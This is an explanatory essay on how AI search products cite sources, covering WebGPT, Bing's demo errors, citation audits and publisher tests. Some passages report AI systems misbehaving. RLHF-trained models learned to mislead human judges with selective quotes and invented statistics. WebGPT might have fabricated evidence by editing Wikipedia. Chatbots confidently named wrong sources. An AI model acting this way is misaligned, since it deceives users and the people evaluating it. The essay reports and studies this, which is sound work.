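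Yu, Min and colleagues (2023) observe in *CREPE* that people often build false assumptions into their questions when they ask about unfamiliar topics. People who don't know a topic well are also the least likely to notice that an answer has accepted a false assumption.

Some questions require the model to make assumptions. Nakano and colleagues asked the cloned model what a wedding looks like and collected 64 answers. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. A reader would not notice this from the references, since each could accurately describe an American wedding.

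References also make an answer look more authoritative. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but the researchers feared that people would rely on it too much because they tend to trust automated systems. Later experiments tested how citations affect readers' trust.

A more capable model might create evidence as well as select it. Nakano and colleagues point out that if WebGPT had been able to fill in web forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to produce a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably have rewarded it for doing so. WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, and they judged the risk from it to be very low.

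### Later evidence, and debate as a remedy

A later experiment tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model long passages, each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. The researchers then recruited 35 people, who could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge which answer was correct.

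They trained the model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one that had learned from the general preferences of chatbot users. Approval of the model's answers rose by 6.0 percentage points with the first and 9.4 with the second, while the share of correct answers barely changed. People also became worse at catching errors. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second.

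Wen and colleagues read the arguments and found that the model sometimes picked fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. OpenAI had predicted this behaviour, which made errors hard to catch even for people who checked the evidence against the passage. The model also invented evidence, including statistics. It had done so before training too, but people found the later inventions more convincing.

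The experiment differs from WebGPT in three important ways. WebGPT's program rejected any quotation that was not on the page, which rules out invented passages but not selective ones. OpenAI's raters had no three-minute limit and spent about ten minutes on each comparison. But Wen and colleagues' judges could see the whole passage, while OpenAI's raters saw only what WebGPT quoted.

Nakano and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the wish example, one model might quote the page about the power of thought, and another would earn its reward by finding evidence that thinking alone does not make wishes come true. The rater would see both, so a model that quoted selectively would risk losing when its opponent produced the evidence it had left out.

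OpenAI did not build debate into WebGPT. For debate to work, the second model must be able to find the contrary evidence, and raters must be able to tell which side has the better evidence. Judging the evidence may be hard on technical subjects, where each side could quote a respectable source that the rater is not qualified to assess.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) tried a simpler form of help, in which a model writes criticisms of an answer in ordinary language and people read them while they look for flaws. With this help, people found more flaws in all three sets of answers tested. To catch selective quotation on the web, such a critic would also have to search for the pages that the answer left out.

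## How citations entered chat products

Perplexity, Microsoft's new Bing and a browsing version of ChatGPT all appeared between December 2022 and March 2023, and all three put links to web pages in their answers. They closely resemble WebGPT but are not necessarily descended from it. OpenAI mentioned the research prototypes when it gave ChatGPT a browser, but Microsoft did not mention them, and Perplexity's founders give a different account of their product's origins.

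### Perplexity's footnotes

Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast how the product came to cite sources (*Transcript for Aravind Srinivas*). The company's first employee asked about health insurance, which the founders knew nothing about. Srinivas found Google little help because insurers pay to appear in its results. The founders connected GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to their workplace messaging program and asked it instead. Some of its answers were wrong, and at first the founders couldn't tell which.

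Srinivas and his co-founder Denis Yarats had both been academics. When Srinivas wrote his first paper, senior colleagues told him to back every sentence with a citation or his own experimental result. The founders decided to apply the same rule to a chatbot, and noticed that Wikipedia already has this rule for its editors.

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Yarats told IEEE Spectrum that people were asking ChatGPT questions that Perplexity's bot could answer and ChatGPT couldn't, so the company built a simple website for the bot in two days. He admits it "didn't work super well", but people liked it. NYU's *From research to real world impact* (2025) dates the formal launch to a week after ChatGPT's. At the time the company was also working on a tool for querying databases in ordinary language, which the search engine soon overshadowed.

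According to Srinivas, Perplexity runs an ordinary search, opens the results and extracts the relevant paragraphs. It gives a language model these paragraphs and the question, and instructs it to write a concise answer with suitable footnotes. This is retrieval-augmented generation with an added instruction to cite sources. OpenAI had needed over 6,000 demonstrations to teach GPT-3 to browse, quote and cite, but Perplexity's software did the browsing, so the model only had to write the answer. The software developer Willison (2024) describes the early product as a wrapper that connected GPT-3.5 to Bing. He notes that by January 2024 Perplexity had its own search index and was using versions of two openly available models.

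Srinivas says the rule forces the chatbot to say only what it can find on the internet. An instruction cannot guarantee that, and he accepts that some answers will contain hallucinations. When Perplexity launched, people argued over whether to keep a panel of ordinary search links for such cases. The company made the written answer the main thing on the page, betting that errors would become rarer as models and search improved.

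By April 2023 the footnotes had become a selling point. Fortune (2023) reported that Perplexity cited a source for every factual sentence and that Srinivas hoped its accuracy would set it apart from other chatbots. A footnote on every sentence makes an answer easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Researchers soon began measuring how often the cited pages supported the sentences that cited them.

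### Bing's references

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a new version of Bing that could chat, and promised that it "cites all its sources". It opened as a limited preview with a waiting list. It used a language model from OpenAI that Microsoft later identified as GPT-4.

Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* describes Prometheus, the system that connected the GPT model to the search engine. One component, the Bing Orchestrator, uses Bing and the model to produce a series of search queries from the user's question and the conversation so far. Prometheus then gives the search results to the model, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The answer includes citations within its sentences.

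Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), published in April, gave a fuller account. The model receives the user's message, the recent conversation, text from the top search results and a set of standing instructions called the "metaprompt". One instruction is to base its answer on the search results. A "Learn more" section below the answer links to the pages used.

Microsoft gives a sample answer for someone planning an anniversary trip from London. The answer attributes a list of four cities within three hours' flight, including Reykjavik, to "one source", but the sentence has two reference numbers. A reader who wants to check Reykjavik may have to read both pages.

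Under the document's definition, a statement counts as grounded if the search results, Bing's own store of fact-checked information or earlier parts of the chat support it. A statement could therefore be grounded even though none of the linked pages supports it.

### What went wrong in the Bing demonstration

At the launch, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi opened the investor website of Gap, the clothing company, and asked the chatbot for the main points of its latest quarterly results. He called the result a "massive time savings". The following Monday, independent researcher Dmitri Brereton published a comparison of the chatbot's answers with their sources. The AI Incident Database preserves it as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Gap's original results are in its own release (Gap Inc., 2022).

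| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's release |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% unadjusted) |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 3.7 percentage points | 3.7 points adjusted, 4.8 unadjusted |
| Operating margin, adjusted | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% unadjusted) |
| Diluted earnings per share, adjusted | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 unadjusted) |
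| Sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |

The adjusted figures leave out one-off items, such as a charge related to Gap's Yeezy clothing line.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. A reader who searched the release for the 5.9% or the $0.42 would find neither. A reader who searched for the 37.4% would find a match and might well stop there, without noticing that it is the gross margin before adjustment.

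Brereton also made a mistake when he wrote that the merchandise margin fell by 4.8 points after adjustment. Gap gives 4.8 as the unadjusted figure and 3.7 as the adjusted one, so Bing's number was correct if it was meant to be adjusted, as the rest of its sentence suggests.

Mehdi then asked for a table comparing Gap with Lululemon, another clothing company. The South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, a reprint of a CNBC report, lists the table's mistakes. Bing gave Lululemon a gross margin of 58.7% instead of 55.9%. It put Gap's cash at $1.4 billion instead of $679 million, and its inventory at $1.9 billion instead of $3.04 billion.

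Mehdi had already opened Gap's site, so finding the right document was not the problem. The model may not have received all of the text. Two weeks into the preview, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data to make answers more accurate, but it did not publicly say what had caused the Gap errors.

In another part of the demonstration, Bing listed the drawbacks of a Bissell pet vacuum as weak suction, noise and a 16-foot cord, and cited an article from the home-improvement outlet HGTV. Brereton found none of these drawbacks in the article, which was about a cordless vacuum. He noticed that Bissell sells a corded model under the same name, so Bing may have described one product and cited a page about the other. A reader who opened the link could discover the mismatch, but could not tell whether the details came from another web page or from the model's training.

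Reporters found similar errors when they tried the preview themselves. Kelly's *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors* describes CNN's tests. Bing cited a Healthline article about baby cribs for details the article did not contain, including a "water-resistant mattress pad". When asked about Meta's results, Bing began with "according to the press release" and gave revenue as $34.12 billion, up from the year before. Revenue had actually fallen, to $32.17 billion.

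These examples come from a few closely examined answers, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they are some evidence about whether people check. Reporters had watched the demonstration, and over a million people had signed up for the preview within 48 hours, yet the errors attracted little notice until Brereton's post. He told CNBC that he had not been looking for mistakes and found them only while writing a comparison of Microsoft's launch with Google's.

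Viewers had been quicker to catch an error by Google's chatbot, Bard, which credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken that picture in 2004. Anyone who knew some astronomy could spot the mistake, while most people would have to look up Gap's operating margin. Gordon (2023) reports in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard's error came to light.

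Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview and was using the findings to improve Bing. In its April document, the company warned that unsupported statements might be more common in answers about calculations, company earnings, precise dates and prices, and asked users to check the linked pages.

### Are these products descendants of the prototypes?

The best evidence that chat products drew on the research prototypes concerns ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), published on 23 March, OpenAI introduced add-ons that let the chatbot use outside services, starting with a small number of developers and paying subscribers. One add-on was a web browser. OpenAI said past work had motivated it, and named WebGPT, GopherCite, BlenderBot 2 and LaMDA 2.

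The listed contributors include Jacob Hilton, who helped lead WebGPT, and Jacob Menick, the first author of the GopherCite paper. Like WebGPT, the plugin used a text-based browser and searched with Bing. It could fetch pages but not submit forms, the same restriction that had kept WebGPT from editing Wikipedia to create its own evidence.

OpenAI named the research prototypes as a reason for letting a model read the internet, but it gave separate reasons for citing sources, saying that citations help users verify answers and give credit to the people who made the content. One of the prototypes, BlenderBot 2, did not cite sources. OpenAI did not say whether its browsing plugin reused WebGPT's demonstrations, its reward model or the program that checked quotations. The plugin can fairly be called a descendant of the prototypes in the sense that earlier work inspired it and some of the same people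 built it.

Bing's connection to the research prototypes is indirect. In its launch post and its account of Prometheus, Microsoft credits OpenAI's models and its own search technology, and names no research prototype. The OpenAI model behind Bing did build on lessons from ChatGPT, which Hilton says grew out of a chat version of WebGPT. This links the language models but doesn't show that Bing's citations came from WebGPT. WebGPT had itself depended on Bing for its searches.

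Perplexity resembles the research prototypes, but nothing in Srinivas's account of its origins points to one. He worked at OpenAI before he started the company in 2022, so he may well have known about WebGPT, which OpenAI had presented the year before. His account may be incomplete, but in it he traces the idea to academic papers and Wikipedia. Metzler and colleagues had also held up Wikipedia as a model for a system that cites its evidence, and two groups could easily have arrived at the same design from such a familiar example.

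### From the plugin to deep research

On 3 July 2023 OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's browsing feature because users could sometimes get it to reproduce the full text of a page, which OpenAI said was unfair to the owners of the content. OpenAI brought browsing back for paying customers on 27 September, with direct links to sources.

Search became a regular part of ChatGPT on 31 October 2024, again for paying customers first. Answers now had links in the text and a "Sources" button that opened a list beside the conversation. Google had already begun showing AI Overviews, short summaries with links, above ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024. Anthropic added web search with citations to its chatbot, Claude, in March 2025.

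OpenAI's deep research, released on 2 February 2025, returned to an approach closer to WebGPT's. It spends up to half an hour searching, reading and deciding what to look for next, then writes a long report with citations. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks, a method that had improved WebGPT's results so little that the company left it out of the main tests.

A long report gives the reader more to check. WebGPT's answers were a few paragraphs long and drew on a handful of saved passages, while a deep research report can contain dozens of links, each to a whole page.

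The basic format has changed little. Quartz's *What is Perplexity AI* describes Perplexity's answers as ordinary prose with numbered citations that readers can click to verify what they read, a description that would also have fit the product in early 2023.

### From a quotation to a link

GopherCite quoted its evidence word for word beside its answer. WebGPT also cited passages, and a program had matched each one against the page. A numbered link gives only the page, so readers have to find the supporting lines themselves.

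To check the operating margin in Bing's summary of the Gap release, a reader has to open a long document, find the right line and choose between two values. The summary gave the margin as 5.9%. If Bing had quoted the line that gives the adjusted margin as 3.9%, readers could have seen the error immediately.

A link has advantages too. A short quotation can mislead if the next sentence on the page qualifies it, but a reader who opens the page can see the context, though not the other pages that disagree. A link can also bring visitors to the site. Microsoft called this traffic important for a healthy web, and OpenAI invited ideas for sending more of it. Many publishers were not satisfied with the arrangement.

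OpenAI included citations in WebGPT mainly to help the people who judged the model's answers during training. In chat products, citations were also meant to credit publishers and let readers check claims. A link alone can credit a publisher, but it has to lead to the relevant passage for a reader to verify a claim quickly.

### Features that return exact passages

Some developer tools still quote passages from sources. Anthropic released one, Citations, in January 2025. The developer supplies the documents, and the system divides ordinary text into sentences. As Claude writes, it indicates which sentences support a statement. The system then returns those sentences word for word, with their position in the document.

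The quoted words come from the document itself, so Claude cannot invent them or get their position wrong. WebGPT's check on quotations gave a similar guarantee.

Neither system guarantees that the cited passage supports the claim. Suppose a developer supplies the page about Marrowby Bridge, which says building work began in 1929. Claude could write that the bridge opened in 1929 and cite that sentence. The answer would be wrong even though Citations returned the sentence accurately. But the reader would see the words "building work began" and have a good chance of noticing the error.

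For each link, OpenAI's web search for developers returns the page's address and title, and the position of the words in the answer that the link belongs to. A developer can use the position to put the footnote in the right place, but it does not show where the evidence is on the cited page.

### Citing while writing or matching afterwards

Chat products use both of the citation methods that Metzler and colleagues compared in 2021. Some models write citations as part of the answer, choosing from numbered pages or passages in their input, while other systems look for sources that match the answer after it is written.

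Srinivas says Perplexity's model cites sources as it writes. Claude does too when a developer uses Anthropic's Citations feature. The clearest public example of matching sources to an answer afterwards is a button that Google added to Bard in September 2023. After Bard answered, the button searched the web and highlighted statements for which it found similar content and others for which it found conflicting content. The pages it linked to were not necessarily ones that Bard had used.

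Microsoft's description of Bing does not specify whether the language model or the software around it chose the citation numbers. Microsoft attributes the placement of citations in sentences to Prometheus, which includes both. OpenAI did not explain how the browsing plugin attached its citations either.

Readers can't tell from a numbered citation whether the model relied on the source, and even a detailed description of the citation method would not tell them. A model that cites as it writes can still answer from memory, and a program that matches sources to the text afterwards may happen to find the page the model used.

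## Human checks of cited answers, statement by statement

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports that, on average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in answers from Bing Chat, Perplexity, NeevaAI and YouChat. The Stanford University researchers collected the answers in February and March 2023 and paid people to compare them with the cited pages. A 2026 survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, still calls the study the foundational audit of its kind.

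### Questions and annotators

Liu and colleagues left out ChatGPT and Bard, which did not put citations in their answers at the time. They put 1,450 questions to each of the four products and kept only the first reply. The questions were:

- 700 past Google searches, in seven groups according to whether Wikipedia answers them with a paragraph, a list, a table or not at all
- 300 questions from ELI5, the Reddit forum that also supplied most of WebGPT's questions
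- 150 how-to searches based on WikiHow articles
- 150 debate questions, such as whether private companies should manage public utilities, which an OpenAI model had generated
- 150 essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford.

The researchers sent half of the Reddit questions to the products as soon as someone posted them, before a search engine could have indexed the threads and their replies. They also shortened the WikiHow titles to a few keywords, because the full titles produced answers that mostly copied WikiHow.

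The researchers recruited 34 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each had to pass a test on five sample answers first. An answer with citations took about four minutes, in three steps:

1. Read the question and the answer, with the citations hidden, and rate on a five-point scale how fluent and how helpful the answer is.
2. Look at the answer sentence by sentence and remove any sentence that does not need a source.
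3. Open the pages cited for each remaining sentence and judge whether each page supports all of it, part of it or none of it. If there are several citations, also judge whether the pages together support the whole sentence.

Very few sentences dropped out at the second step. The guidelines required a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue". They exempted only things like questions to the user and the chatbot's remarks about itself. OpenAI's raters had followed a more lenient rule for WebGPT that counted common knowledge as supported.

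In the third step, annotators judged whether the sentence would be true with "according to the citation" in front of it. To check consistency, three people judged the same 250 answers, and any two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence. A different annotator might therefore have disagreed with nearly one judgement in five, which matters less for an average over thousands of sentences than for any single one.

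### How the two measures work

Citation recall is the share of statements needing verification that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. As formulas:

recall = fully supported statements / statements that need verification

precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single citation does so alone.

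Suppose a chatbot writes five sentences about the invented Marrowby Bridge:

| Sentence | What the cited pages contain | Sentence fully supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Page A gives 1931 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It is made of steel and has two lanes. | Page B mentions the steel, page C the lanes | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A local firm designed it. | Page A names the firm as local | Yes | 1 of 1 |
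| The council repaired it in 1987 and 1994. | Page D mentions only 1987, page E no repairs | No | 0 of 2 |
| It is the longest bridge in the county. | No citation | No | None |

Three of the five sentences are fully supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. Page D gets no credit for the correct date because nothing supports the other date. The last sentence lowers recall but doesn't affect precision.

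A developer could raise recall by attaching every available page to every sentence, but precision would fall sharply. Citing a source for only the best-supported sentence would raise precision but lower recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are high.

The paper includes a real answer about the James Webb Space Telescope that scores one in three on both measures. The answer's first sentence has no citation. The second says the telescope took the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system, the same mistake Bard had made in February. It also says the telescope took a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a formation in the Eagle Nebula. This second sentence cites a NASA page that reports only that the telescope had confirmed its first planet outside the solar system, and a CNN page that covers only the Pillars.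 The third sentence has one citation, which supports it.

### What the annotators found

| Product | Recall | Precision | Fluency (out of 5) | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.43 | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.51 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.59 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.48 | 4.50 |

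Bing Chat's citations usually supported the sentences they were attached to, but about 41% of its sentences lacked full support. Perplexity had the highest recall (the share of sentences fully supported by their citations), but nearly a third of its sentences still lacked full support, and more than a quarter of its citations did not support the sentences they were attached to.

The study's best-known result is the average recall of 51.5%. YouChat lowers this average considerably because it often gave no citations, and the other three products average 65.0%. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the questions, whereas the others answered nearly all of them. It could do this because its answers appeared on an ordinary search results page. Skipping hard questions might have raised its scores, but it did not have the highest score on either measure.

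The kind of question made a large difference, especially to recall. These figures are averages over the four products for some of the twelve groups of questions:

| Kind of question | Example | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Souls essay | Should wealth be inheritable? | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| New Reddit question | where does the deleted data go | 46.0% | 71.3% |
| Google search, answer spread over a table | where does copa airlines fly in the united states | 47.1% | 71.1% |
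| Debate | Should controversial opinions be censored on social media? | 47.9% | 70.3% |
| How-to | age paper using tea | 52.5% | 78.7% |
| Google search, short answer in a paragraph | what is the queen of spain's name | 65.9% | 81.5% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends mainly on whether the search finds a page that answers the question. If it doesn't, the model still writes an answer, which includes some sentences that no source supports. Perplexity's recall ranged from 85.3% on Google searches with a short answer in a list to 58.1% on new Reddit questions. An audit with a different mix of questions could therefore produce quite different percentages for the same product.

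### Usefulness and copying

Products with more precise citations tended to get lower usefulness ratings. Bing Chat ranked first for precision and last for usefulness, and YouChat the reverse. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.96 between the two measures, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Annotators rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so YouChat's imprecise citations could not have lowered its rating.

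Liu and colleagues propose copying as the explanation. A page almost always supports a sentence copied from it, but that sentence may not answer the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements from pages on biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer was on the wrong subject. A model that departs from its sources can write something more relevant, but it is more likely to make claims they don't support.

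To test this, the researchers compared each supported or partly supported sentence with the lines annotators had copied from the cited page. On BLEU, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 100, Bing Chat scored 44.1 and Perplexity 22.3, with the other two in between. Overlap correlated with precision at 0.80.

Both correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The four products' averages alone reproduce them, so each is effectively based on four data points. The link between copying and precision also depends on including Bing Chat. Among the other three products, Perplexity copied least and had the highest precision.

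The paper also claims that the responses that seem more helpful are often the ones with inaccurate citations, but a comparison of four products cannot establish that about individual responses. Across the twelve groups of questions, usefulness ratings tend to rise with citation precision, with a correlation of about +0.74 between the averages in the paper. All Souls essay questions had the lowest averages for both, while Google searches with a short answer in a paragraph did well. Easy questions probably lead to answers that are both helpful and well sourced, whichever product is used.

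### Support from a poor source

Liu and colleagues did not ask annotators whether the statements were true, because they considered that too difficult to judge for all but the simplest claims. A false sentence copied from an unreliable page therefore gets full marks if the answer cites that page.

*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited people with formal training and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their own work, then went through the answers sentence by sentence. They judged whether each claim was correct, as well as whether the evidence supported it and whether the source was reliable. Bing Chat produced 470 of the answers, and the rest came from systems the researchers had built with GPT-4.

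The experts found that about 35% of medical claims and 31% of legal claims lacked full support. About 51% of the medical claims had a source they did not consider reliable. Even so, they rated more than 85% of claims in many fields as probably or definitely correct, which suggests that many true statements came with poor evidence.

These percentages combine all the systems, including some that looked for sources only after writing and one that produced web addresses from memory, so they do not describe Bing Chat alone. The rule on which claims need a source was also looser than in the Stanford audit. The experts thought 17–22% of claims needed no citation. When a system searched before writing, 18% of the claims that needed a citation lacked one.

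*Evaluating the Reliability and Accuracy of an AI-Powered Search Engine* uses evidence-based assessments to check answers from Copilot, Bing Chat's successor, about whether dietary supplements work. Only 179 of 540 answers (33.1%) were accurate, and Copilot cited many unverified websites.

### Have the figures improved?

The products in the Stanford audit have changed a lot since March 2023. Neeva closed its search engine later that year, and Microsoft renamed Bing Chat. The later studies with human judges differ from the audit in what they tested or how they scored it, so they do not show whether scores on the audit's measures have risen.

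The largest human checks come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual series of evaluations organised with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams submit systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of web passages, and trained NIST assessors compare the sentences in the answers with the passages they cite. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, report 6,742 judgements that people made without help from a model. The assessors found full support in 41% of cases, partial support in 25% and none in 35%.

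A year later the questions were longer and more complex. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the human assessors' scores ranged from 0.84 for the best system to below 0.05 for the worst.

TREC adapted its two measures from the Stanford audit but gives half a point for partial support and checks only the first citation in each sentence. Under these rules, the Marrowby answer's recall would stay at 60%, but its precision would rise from 67% to 75%. TREC also judged research entries, some of them experimental, rather than products the public uses.

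The 2025 results partly support the idea that copying improves citation scores but makes answers less useful. The entry with the best support score, 0.84, covered only 6% of the essential points that assessors wanted in an answer. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it put its answers together without a language model. The entry that covered the most essential points, 39%, had a support score of only 0.36. But several entries did badly on both measures.

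The TREC data also show that human judges make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues took 537 cases in which an assessor and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had disagreed, and asked another person to judge them. Where the first assessor had worked without seeing the model's verdict, the new judge agreed with that assessor 31% of the time and with GPT-4o 51% of the time. Agreement across all cases would be much higher, because these were only the disputed ones. Some assessors had overlooked a supporting line in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew.

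TREC's passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, while the Stanford annotators had to search whole web pages, so they may well have missed supporting lines too. If so, the products' true scores in 2023 were somewhat higher than the published ones.

Studies of products with human judges have been small. For *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 21 people tried Perplexity, Copilot and You.com on questions in their own fields of expertise and on debate topics. All 21 reported citations that did not support the text, and 18 complained of claims with no citation. One participant recognised a statement as true but could not find it in the cited source. These figures are counts of participants who noticed a problem, so they do not give an error rate for the citations.

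*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations for Anterior Cruciate Ligament*, a study of questions about knee injuries, reports a more favourable result. Google's Gemini cited 25 medical papers, and 23 properly supported its statements, which corresponds roughly to a precision of 92%. In one of the two failures, it presented a paper's hypothesis as an established fact. The study used only 11 questions, and the count leaves out statements that had no citation.

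For larger samples of recent products, researchers have mostly used a model as the judge and had people check part of its work. Two such studies of Google's AI Overviews reached very different results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 84.6% of 98,020 claims were clearly supported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers medical questions, found that 47.1% of statements were supported, or 56.7% after a correction based on human judgements.

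The medical figure also leaves out 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. If those counted as unsupported, as they would have in the Stanford audit, the corrected share would fall from 56.7% to about 40%. That is below the 51.5% average from 2023, but the questions were all medical and a model did most of the judging.

There is also no standard way to correct the results when a model does the checking. In the medical study, the human judgements raised the estimate. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and agreed with the model 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model rated the claim as fully supported and the researchers did not.

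## Tests by journalists and publishers

A news organisation that tests a chatbot on its own articles already knows each article's content, publication date and URL, whereas the Stanford annotators had to look for supporting lines on pages they had never seen.

### Tracing an excerpt to its article

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight chatbots with web search, as described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. According to Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025), in *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, this matters to publishers because ordinary search engines send readers to news sites, while these chatbots repackage the information themselves.

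The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 publishers and took an excerpt from each, using only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every chatbot, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They then checked whether each response gave the right article, publisher and address.

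The chatbots gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Their failures differed a good deal:

| Chatbot | Result, out of 200 queries each |
|---|---|
| Perplexity (free) | Wrong on 37% |
| Perplexity Pro | More right answers than the free version, but also more wrong ones |
| ChatGPT | Wrong on 67% (134 queries); never declined to answer |
| DeepSeek | Credited the wrong source 115 times |
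| Copilot | Declined more queries than it answered |
| Gemini | One completely correct answer; over half of its responses had broken or invented links |
| Grok 2 | Often linked to a publisher's homepage instead of the article |
| Grok 3 | Wrong on 94%; 154 links led to error pages |

ChatGPT expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Even if all 15 were wrong, it gave another 119 wrong answers without expressing doubt.

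According to Columbia Journalism Review, the paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also had higher error rates. This is possible because the error rate is a share of all queries, and declining to answer doesn't count as an error. Suppose one chatbot gives 30 right answers and 40 wrong ones and declines 30 times, while another gives 40 right answers and 55 wrong ones and declines five times. The second has a higher error rate, but its answers are about as likely to be right (42%, compared with 43% for the first).

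These percentages do not measure how often chatbots miscite news in ordinary use. Few people paste in a passage and ask where it came from. An ordinary search engine suits that task because it can match the exact words, whereas a chatbot may write its own query, as BlenderBot 2 did, and lose the wording that makes the passage easy to find. The researchers also ran each query only once, and say that a repeat would probably produce different outputs.

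When the chatbots in the test failed to find an article, most of them usually named the wrong one instead of reporting that they hadn't found it.

### How a correct claim gets a second-hand citation

Search tools collect web pages with crawlers, programs that visit sites automatically. A publisher can ask a crawler to stay away by naming it in a file called robots.txt. The file is not legally binding, and a publisher can only name a crawler it knows about. The crawlers for three of the eight chatbots (DeepSeek and both versions of Grok) were not publicly known.

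When a publisher blocks a chatbot's crawler, the block covers the publisher's own site but not copies of its articles elsewhere. Suppose the Marrowby Gazette reports that a bridge will close for repairs, and a news portal republishes the article under a syndication agreement. The Gazette blocks the crawler but the portal does not, so the chatbot finds the portal's copy, correctly says that the bridge will close, and links to the portal.

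An audit like the Stanford one would count this citation as fully supported, because the linked page contains the claim. But it is still the wrong citation for the Gazette, because the portal gets the credit and any visitors, and the chatbot has used an article the Gazette tried to withhold. The copy may also lack corrections the Gazette has since made.

Something similar happened to USA Today. It blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News.

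In other cases the researchers could not tell how a chatbot had found an article. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that block its crawler. The free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the publisher blocks Perplexity. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar suspect that Perplexity ignored the block, but accept that a chatbot could learn about an article from other pages that refer to it. Perplexity, which says it respects robots.txt, did not reply to their request for comment.

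Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of citations, and that publishers could use robots.txt to manage how they appear in its search. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt and the wishes of sites that don't want their content used with its AI models.

Access to an article does not ensure a correct citation either. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, probably because it shares a crawler with Bing and blocking it would remove them from Bing's results. Copilot still declined most of the queries. Ten publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. It sometimes declined to answer because the excerpt seemed to be about politics.

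Some publishers license their content to AI companies, which often receive it directly and do not need to crawl the site. Their chatbots can still cite copies instead of the originals. The Texas Tribune has a partnership with Perplexity, but Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of the Tribune's ten test articles, and the free version cited an unofficial copy of one. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner has a deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified one of the paper's ten test articles and did not link to it.

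Time, which has deals with both companies, was among the publishers that the chatbots identified most accurately. Its chief operating officer, Mark Howard, said the companies intended to present its work accurately but had not promised to be right every time. The test used only ten articles per publisher, too few to establish whether a deal makes accurate citation more likely.

### The BBC tests assistants on its own news

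In a study published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity ordinary questions about the news, which is closer to how people use chatbots. The BBC gave them access to its website during the test and told them to use BBC articles where possible (Owen, 2025). BBC journalists who were experts in the topics then reviewed the answers.

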